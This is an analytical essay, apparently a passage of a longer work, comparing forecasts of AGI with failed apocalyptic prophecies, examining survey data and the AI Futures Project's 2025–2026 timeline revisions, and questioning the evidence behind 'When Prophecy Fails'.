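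The 0.5% is only a rough starting point. Laplace's rule treats the 200 prophecies as separate trials, but many of them are readings of the same few books, and the Californian broadcaster Harold Camping supplied several dates himself. If the 200 amount to only ten independent attempts, the starting probability is 1/12, or about 8%. But the rule would also have given the first prophet a 50% chance of being right, which is far too high, and starting from a lower figure would lower the final estimate.

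### Which failures to count

Every prediction belongs to many classes of similar cases with different success rates, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. Briggs's class consists of claims that a godlike being is coming, possibly soon, and will bring people paradise or ruin depending on how they prepare. No one making such a claim has been right. A commenter offered three other cases: a physicist warning in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor demanding a lockdown in January 2020, and an Aztec scout reporting strangers in giant boats in 1519. In the commenter's Aztec case, priests who have wrongly warned that the sun might not rise now say that a god has returned. Historians doubt that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, but the invasion was real, and an official who ignored the scout because of the priests' record would have made a disastrous mistake.

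The commenter chose his three cases because the warnings came true, so they are no more representative than a list of failed messiahs. A success rate for doctors' warnings would also have to count false alarms such as the one in 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Palladium proposes comparing concern about AGI with earlier fears of technology instead of with religious prophecies. It says popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation began only after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 nearly every pundit feared that increasingly powerful weapons would end civilisation, and Palladium grants that they were right that weapons would become more powerful.

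Failed predictions of disaster are hard to count, because a warning that people act on successfully can later look like a false alarm. Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and he was wrong. In 1974, chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is recovering. The chemists were right even though the disaster did not happen, so a simple count of disasters that never came is unfair to the people who predicted them.

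*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* uses climate science as the model of a trustworthy warning. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all projected warming, and ten projected about as much as thermometers later recorded. The essay contrasts this record with what it describes as a history of broken promises in AI research. A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that the essay judged climate scientists by their intermediate forecasts but AI researchers by the final catastrophe, which has happened in neither field.

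The commenter was right, and AI has intermediate forecasts too. Another commenter listed advances that came sooner than people had predicted, such as the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and the essay's author conceded that these made the risk somewhat more credible. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for a range of such milestones with the outcomes, and AI reached some of them years early. But successes of this kind support predictions of the next advance much better than the prediction that AI will end civilisation, just as accurate temperature forecasts do not establish that warming will end it.

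The author also said that AI could not outrank climate change as a priority until general AI existed. That rule is too strict for any forecast. As one reader pointed out, a scientist first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had observed the planet warming. He had no disaster to point to, but his proposal was not a prophecy, because he had a physical mechanism.

Predictions of new technologies form another class. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and they were built within his lifetime, even though Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Fusion power has taken longer than predicted. The physicist Homi Bhabha said in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. No laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers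 had put in until 2022, and no power station yet sells electricity from fusion. Nobody doubted that fusion was possible, because it powers the sun. The human brain similarly shows that matter can be intelligent, but not how long engineers will need to match it.

A reference class could even consist of the AI safety community's own earlier bets. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls meeting people who had staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought it was a bad bet, but it succeeded beyond what he could have imagined. This supports their judgement about AI's importance, although Matthews is more likely to remember the people who became influential, and their views on human extinction have not yet been tested.

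### Forecasts of human-level AI before 2016

The closest comparison is with earlier forecasts of AGI. Muehlhauser (2016) studied them for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to see whether present-day forecasters should adjust their dates for past mistakes. Some of the early forecasts were clearly wrong. In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, according to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a page of course notes. In 1965, Simon said that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky said that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

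In 1973, James Lighthill's report on British AI research found that most people in the field admitted they were disappointed with its progress. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981 and cost the government $850 million, ended in 1992 with little to show.

Anecdotes like these do not show how often predictions fail, because people collect them for having failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, for example, lists only predictions that missed, 29 in total. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a broader collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. By 2012, 15 of the deadlines had passed without human-level AI.

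About a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A cynical explanation is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but late enough that nobody can prove the researcher wrong during their career. The failed predictions had clustered around much the same interval. Armstrong and Sotala also explained why expertise might not help. Experts develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, as a weather forecaster does the next morning, and hardly anyone who predicts AI gets that feedback. If AI depends on new ideas as well as hard work, forecasters must also guess when somebody will have those ideas, which mathematicians seldom attempt even for problems they can state exactly.

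The study also tested a quasi-religious explanation. Some people suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, in a "Rapture of the Nerds". Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, shows almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how far off they thought AI was. Fear of death does not seem to explain the predicted dates, whatever other faults the predictions had.

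One of Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging findings, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from misreading a spreadsheet. Katja Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had mistaken a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority for one recording whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, they still clustered. AGI researchers placed AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, against 27% for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known more, or perhaps only people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it.

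The cleaned collection had 65 predictions. The six from before 1980 all put AI closer than the typical 30 years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. Later forecasters seem to have learned to name later dates, but not much about when AI would arrive, because predictions from before and after 2000 put it about equally far ahead. If they had known roughly when AI was coming, the more recent predictions should have put it fewer years away. AI Impacts cautions that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for such a change to appear. It also found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, presumably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them.

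Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about AI timelines, not that AI is far away. Someone who had been sure that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2050 would, on their advice, have to move some probability to the 2060s and some to the 2020s. The poor record of past predictions counts against anyone confident of a date, including sceptics confident that AGI is distant.

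Applying Laplace's rule to the 15 failures gives the next dated forecast a 1/17 (about 6%) chance of being right, twelve times the figure for religious end dates.

| How strongly the specific evidence favours the claim | Starting from 200 failed end dates | Starting from 15 failed AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No specific evidence | 0.5% | 6% |
| 5 to 1 | 2% | 24% |
| 20 to 1 | 9% | 56% |
| 100 to 1 | 33% | 86% |

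Fifteen forecasts, some of them by people who had read one another, are too few for anyone to adopt 56% as an estimate. Briggs's argument also combines the two columns, although they concern different events. The prophets' errors about the end of the world bear mostly on whether AGI would be a catastrophe or a salvation. The more relevant record for judging whether AGI is near is that of Simon and the others, who were wrong about when a machine would arrive.

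### No survivors to record a success

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* therefore concludes that the long run of failed predictions should reassure us much less than it seems to. The argument comes from Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who call the effect "anthropic shadow". People can look back only on histories that someone survived, so the past looks safer than it was.

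A commenter answered with an analogy in which you toss a biased coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, someone will probably paint your blue tile red. People whose tiles are still blue at the end will on average have seen fewer heads than you would expect from the coin's bias. Their best estimate of the bias is still the proportion of heads they saw, because a blue tile is also more likely if the coin rarely lands heads, and the two effects cancel out. The commenter thought that being alive was like having a blue tile. The essay's author replied that people with red tiles, unlike the dead, are still around to report them, so survivors will always count zero extinctions, however common extinctions are.

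The commenter's argument seems stronger. In an example by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, if each of 200 independent prophecies had carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 13% chance of surviving them all. Its survival is therefore some evidence that the chances were lower. Philosophers still disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way.

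Even if the essay is right, the argument excuses few of the failures on Thelot's list, because most religious prophets expected people to witness the events they predicted. For example, the followers of the American preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and would have known if he had.

The argument that only survivors can look back on failed prophecies is even weaker as a defense of forecasts of AGI's arrival. In 1985 machines plainly could not do all the work a man can do, and nobody had to survive an extinction to see that. If AGI would kill everyone the moment it arrived, survivors would always see the forecasts fail, but there should also have been close calls, as there were with nuclear war. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* points out that AI came slowly because it was hard to build. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*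 is therefore right to count slipping AGI dates as errors. If a predicted year passes without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance has not made much of an error, but one who gave it 90% has, and should be able to say what he learned from it.

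## How forecasts of AGI have moved since 2016

Forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI much earlier between 2020 and 2024. Many of them added a few years in 2025, and in 2026 the ones who work on AI safety moved their dates earlier again, in some cases to 2027.

Forecasters were rarely answering the same question. Katja Grace has surveyed published AI researchers four times for AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the median dates from all four, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2023 results.

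Metaculus users forecast when an AI system will first meet the site's four conditions for general AI. Two groups of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, have used the same definition. One took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and the other is a team called Samotsvety. 80,000 Hours collected their answers. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked a panel of experts and superforecasters a different question and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

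| When | Who answered | Milestone | 50% by | Early tail | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 | — | Portfolio |
| 2020 | Metaculus users | General AI, four conditions | about 2070 | — | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 2059 | — | Portfolio |
| 2022 | 33 superforecasters in the tournament | General AI, four conditions | — | 25% by 2048 | 80,000 Hours |
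| 2023 | Samotsvety | General AI, four conditions | — | 28% by 2030 | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | HLMI | 2042 | — | Portfolio |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus users | General AI, four conditions | 2031 | 25% by 2027 | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2026 | Metaculus users | General AI, four conditions | 2033 | 25% by 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
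| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | — | Forecasting Research Institute |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | General AI, four conditions | October 2032 | — | Metaculus |

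### Published AI researchers

The researchers' median date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024.

The length of the wait is more informative than the date, because even a date that never changes gets a year closer every year. The researchers expected to wait 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If they had kept saying "45 years away", their 2024 answer would have been 2069. Although 18 years falls in the 16-to-25-year range where so many of the old failed predictions clustered, the researchers started well outside that range, and people who predict dates to sound important do not usually start with one 45 years away.

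Grace asks respondents to suppose that scientific activity continues without "major negative disruption", as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains, so all these forecasts exclude the possibility of, for example, a great war. The median researcher in 2022 gave only a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years after HLMI arrived, whereas many safety forecasters expect that step to take a few years at most.

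For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such surveys may attract people who are unusually optimistic about AI's potential. Company researchers tend to give early dates, so having too few of them would make the median too late. A surplus of optimists would have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

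The survey was also out of date when AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so the 2042 median predates the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### Every task and every job

The gap between every task and every occupation in Grace's 2023 survey also appears in the surveys before and after it.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
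|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations is a framing effect. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked each question to a different group of participants, so the gap does not mean that any individual researcher contradicted himself. But both groups came from the same population, so their answers should have been close if the wording did not matter.

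Both groups were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider what is feasible rather than what society will adopt. This was meant to keep them from counting jobs that the public would reserve for humans. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, but to explain any difference between the groups' answers, they would have had to ignore it far more in one version of the question than in the other.

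A more likely explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" is abstract, and a machine-learning researcher may picture tasks that AI already does fairly well. People who get the question about occupations must first think about particular jobs, including a surgeon's and one they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a hard job probably leads them to give a later date. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

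Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. The 2023 survey asked some people for the probability of a milestone by a given year and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability, and the two groups' answers differed greatly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites this difference as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

Neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much weight, because the choice between two wordings shifted the median in the 2024 survey by 56 years, almost three times as far as the HLMI date moved between 2016 and 2024. The direction of movement is more trustworthy, because Grace kept the wordings nearly the same from one survey to the next and the medians for both moved earlier in each survey after 2022. Whatever makes people place "every occupation" so late presumably affected all three surveys.

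### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Metaculus users moved further than the researchers. In 2020 their median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it had fallen to 2031. By February 2026 the dates by which they gave it a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving had each moved two years later, to 2029 and 2033. On 26 July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032, little changed from February. The median on the site's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, was August 2028.

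The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far more sceptical, giving a 25% chance of general AI by 2048 (80,000 Hours has 2047 in its summary table). The next year Samotsvety gave 28% by 2030, under the same definition. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which accounts for some of the difference, and Samotsvety's own forecast in 2022 was for a later arrival. But Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely. 80,000 Hours counts this as a strength because they knew more, and as a weakness because people who already think AI is a big deal are more likely to study it. The tournament's forecasters had a weakness too, since some of their predictions about the growth of computing power for training AI had already failed.

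The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gives the best recent evidence of what people outside the AI safety community expect, but its headline date depends on how it defines AGI. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that was brilliant at programming but mediocre at law would not qualify. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

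The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI of this kind would arrive before 2100, and the 2050 date applies only if it does. Without that condition the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. To find the year in which the overall chance reaches 50%, one needs the point where the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional distribution reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The same calculation turns 25% by 2039 into 20%. These are approximations, since the two medians need not come from the same person, but the experts were plainly more doubtful than "AGI by 2050" suggests. They were not dismissive either. One chance in five by 2039 is a lot for something that many critics call a fantasy.

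The panelists forecast when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, not when it would exist. If an expert expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for another five years, her correct answer is 2045. The 2050 date may therefore be later than the experts' own expectations for the technology, depending on how long they think their colleagues will take to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report that had presented answers to a question of this sort as ordinary probabilities after a critic objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

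The panel also forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. The superforecasters, who had been the sceptics in 2022, gave earlier dates than the experts for both this milestone and AGI. Both groups expected AI to take around twenty years to progress from reliably doing a day's programming to doing nearly all office work, and much of their disagreement with safety forecasters is about the length of that gap.

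All three groups also forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, with medians between three and four hours. METR put an Anthropic model at three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that forecasts of slow progress like these were common among superforecasters and the public.

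### When different people answer

A group's median forecast can change because new people join, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 60 people on a forecasting website expect AGI in 2050 and 40 expect it in 2030, so the median is 2050. If news about a new chatbot then draws in 30 enthusiasts who all expect AGI in 2030, the median falls to 2030.

Something similar may have happened on Metaculus, where nearly 2,000 people have now answered the AGI question. 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI, and a burst of publicity is likely to attract more such people. The respondents to Grace's surveys also changed. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two publication venues, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six. New respondents could account for some of the twelve-year difference between the two surveys' medians, though the 2024 survey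 also drew on six venues and its median was still five years earlier than the 2023 median.

Survey forecasts depend on who answers. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff see the newest systems first, but they also chose to work at an AI company. For either reason, a survey that recruited a few hundred more of them would produce an earlier date.

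A small poll from October 2026 combines all these problems. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so about two-thirds put AGI no more than five years away. Yet 52% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not been trained for. This is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The poll cannot show that researchers have moved their median from 2042 to about 2028, because both the respondents and the definition of AGI were different.

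The best remedy is to follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and spring 2026 to rate the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Their opinions did change, but modestly. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and most individuals changed their answer by less than a point.

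FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* applied the same idea to AGI dates. It tracks Metaculus and about a dozen named forecasters, each of whom has given at least two dated forecasts. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, the Metaculus community and others moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a revision moved their date earlier.

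The chart is rather poor evidence that a dozen people reached the same conclusion independently. Several of them worked on *AI 2027* or on the forecasts behind it, so they read the same evidence and talk to each other. FutureSearch also admits that its common definition of AGI is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The chart is still good evidence that prominent forecasters reversed direction twice.

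Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept the same forecast since 2001, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

### The AI Futures Project, step by step

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have left an unusually full record of how their AGI forecasts have changed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the project published in January 2026, gives Kokotajlo's median dates since 2018 and Lifland's since 2021.

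Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, both inferred from the probability he gave for 2040. By November 2020 he put a 50% chance on a "point of no return" by 2030, which is not quite the same as AGI. His forecast was 2027 from late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, until January 2025.

Lifland started from a more sceptical position. In 2021 his median was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after AI did far better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He had reached 2038 by January 2024, 2035 by the middle of that year and 2032 by December. He no longer remembers all his reasons, but he thinks he moved to 2035 partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. We can't tell from his record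 whether he had absorbed some of the bias he once corrected for or had learned something from well-informed colleagues.

Since 2025 the project has tracked several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes next, because research also takes good judgement about which experiments to run. The project's dates for AGI refer to the last milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

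| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
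| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median to 2028 while they were writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". The other authors' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

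**Late 2025.** Over the rest of the year, Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back by almost three years and Lifland pushed his back by about four. Much of the change came from a new forecasting model the project released in December. With Lifland's best guesses as inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder, in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031.

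About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up its own development before it could do all the coding. The old model had contained a bug and left out diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to take more research than the last. Another year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and another from counting the computing power that experiments use. Most of the rest came from revised estimates of how fast AI was progressing on coding tasks. The project acknowledged that fixing the model had changed its forecasts more than new evidence had.

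Kokotajlo still intuitively expected the Automated Coder in less than five years, but he mostly followed the model. He also widened his distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The revision was real, but some exaggerated it by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, and some presented Lifland's inputs to the model as Kokotajlo's forecast. The *AI 2027* project complained about the coverage in January, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

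**April 2026.** By spring, forecasts were moving earlier instead of later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their forecasts forward by about a year and a half for the Automated Coder and by a similar amount for AGI. Their main evidence was METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They had estimated that this length doubled every five and a half months, and revised that to four (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of how long the tasks must be to indicate an Automated Coder. He had required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and reduced the task length to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

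**August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their dates as only slightly shorter, but they had changed the method. They no longer relied on task length alone, and gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. A simple version of the calculation needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and would have to reach 20 for an Automated Coder, and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. It therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

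log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.2, the same calculation gives almost 33 months, ending in May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them, suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If Kokotajlo had used that doubling time with his original starting uplift, he would have forecast the Automated Coder for late 2027.

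Most of the forecasters were very uncertain about their medians. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by January 2050. Only Kokotajlo was fairly confident, giving a 90% chance by April 2030.

From August on, the dates explicitly assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this had not been clear before, and that some of the forecasters had already been making the assumption while their published notes implied otherwise. Part of any difference between the August dates and earlier ones, including April's, may therefore come from a change in what was being forecast. A reader who expects governments or companies to slow AI down would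 need to add time to the dates published from August on.

**November 2026.** The next change was much bigger. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. They inferred from the report that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

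Extrapolations of several trends mostly put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures about its staff and their work. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

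The project's headline forecast moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back to 2027, but Lifland's own timeline became shorter overall. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In November 2026 he thought a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. Even then, some of the project's authors put the chance of AGI before 2028 below one half.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the 2025 scenario, has published a much wider distribution. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, he estimates that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects a further delay before AI actually does those jobs, with an even chance that the delay lasts less than ten years.

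### Other forecasts from November 2026

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares the project's worries, but its new dates did not persuade him. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, published on 18 November, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Unless someone slowed development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible.

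Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, went further than the AI Futures Project. In mid-November, People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* reported an interview in which he said he expected "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years, or around the end of 2027. He meant systems that match or beat the best human experts in technical, creative and professional work. He stressed that the forecast was his own, not Anthropic's.

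Paul Christiano warned of disaster, including, in Mowshowitz's account, a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. His warning is harder to compare with the other forecasts because it concerns an event rather than a level of ability.

All these people belong to the AI safety community or work close to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median was 2050, answered in April and May, six months before METR's report. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the harder definition and the condition about agreement, and part may come from evidence the panel had not seen. But the panel and the safety forecasters already disagreed by about twenty years in the spring, when both had much the same public evidence.

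## Whether the changing forecasts show learning or date-setting

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Someone who learns from evidence will change a forecast, but so will someone who names a new date whenever the old one becomes awkward. Several habits separate inquiry from dogma:

- Forecasters make claims that could turn out false by a stated time.
- They publish their reasons, so that other people can check them.
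- They revise in both directions, and they do it when evidence arrives, without waiting for a deadline to pass.
- Somebody scores the old forecasts and reports the misses along with the hits.
- People who disagree can say so and still belong.

A dogmatist can have some of these habits, such as publishing his reasoning and making specific predictions. William Miller, the preacher whose followers waited for Christ in October 1844, had published his calculations from the Book of Daniel and originally named a period that ended in March of that year. But the Millerites moved the date only after it had passed, always to a later one, and the only new thing they had learned about the Second Coming was that it had not happened yet.

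### What believers do after a failed prophecy

The standard account of failed prophecy comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers infiltrated a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed aliens sent her messages. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and said flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began recruiting eagerly. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. They argued that people who had given up a lot for the belief, and whose friends shared it, would rather win converts than admit a mistake.

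The story behind this theory, which would lead a critic to expect the AI safety community to get louder after a missed date, may be largely untrue. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had recruited energetically for months before the flood date, and she had clashed with the police over her approaches to high-school students. After the date passed, she recanted and the group broke up.

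Riecken, one of the psychologists, had also interfered, helping to cause the behaviour that they reported as a discovery. The group revered him as "Brother Henry", and on the night of the failed prophecy he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. He told Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, that his own faith was failing. Laughead replied with a long speech in which he said "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts had gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

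Later researchers who observed other groups mostly did not find the same effect. Kelly cites studies of Pentecostals and of a Baha'i group that kept up neither their recruiting nor their enthusiasm, and two studies in which failed dates hurt recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton took the opposing and influential view that failure tends to strengthen religious groups. Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to study than defunct ones, and that two of Melton's five examples collapsed immediately. Kelly may overstate his case. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suspected this, but admitted to having read neither the book nor the archive.

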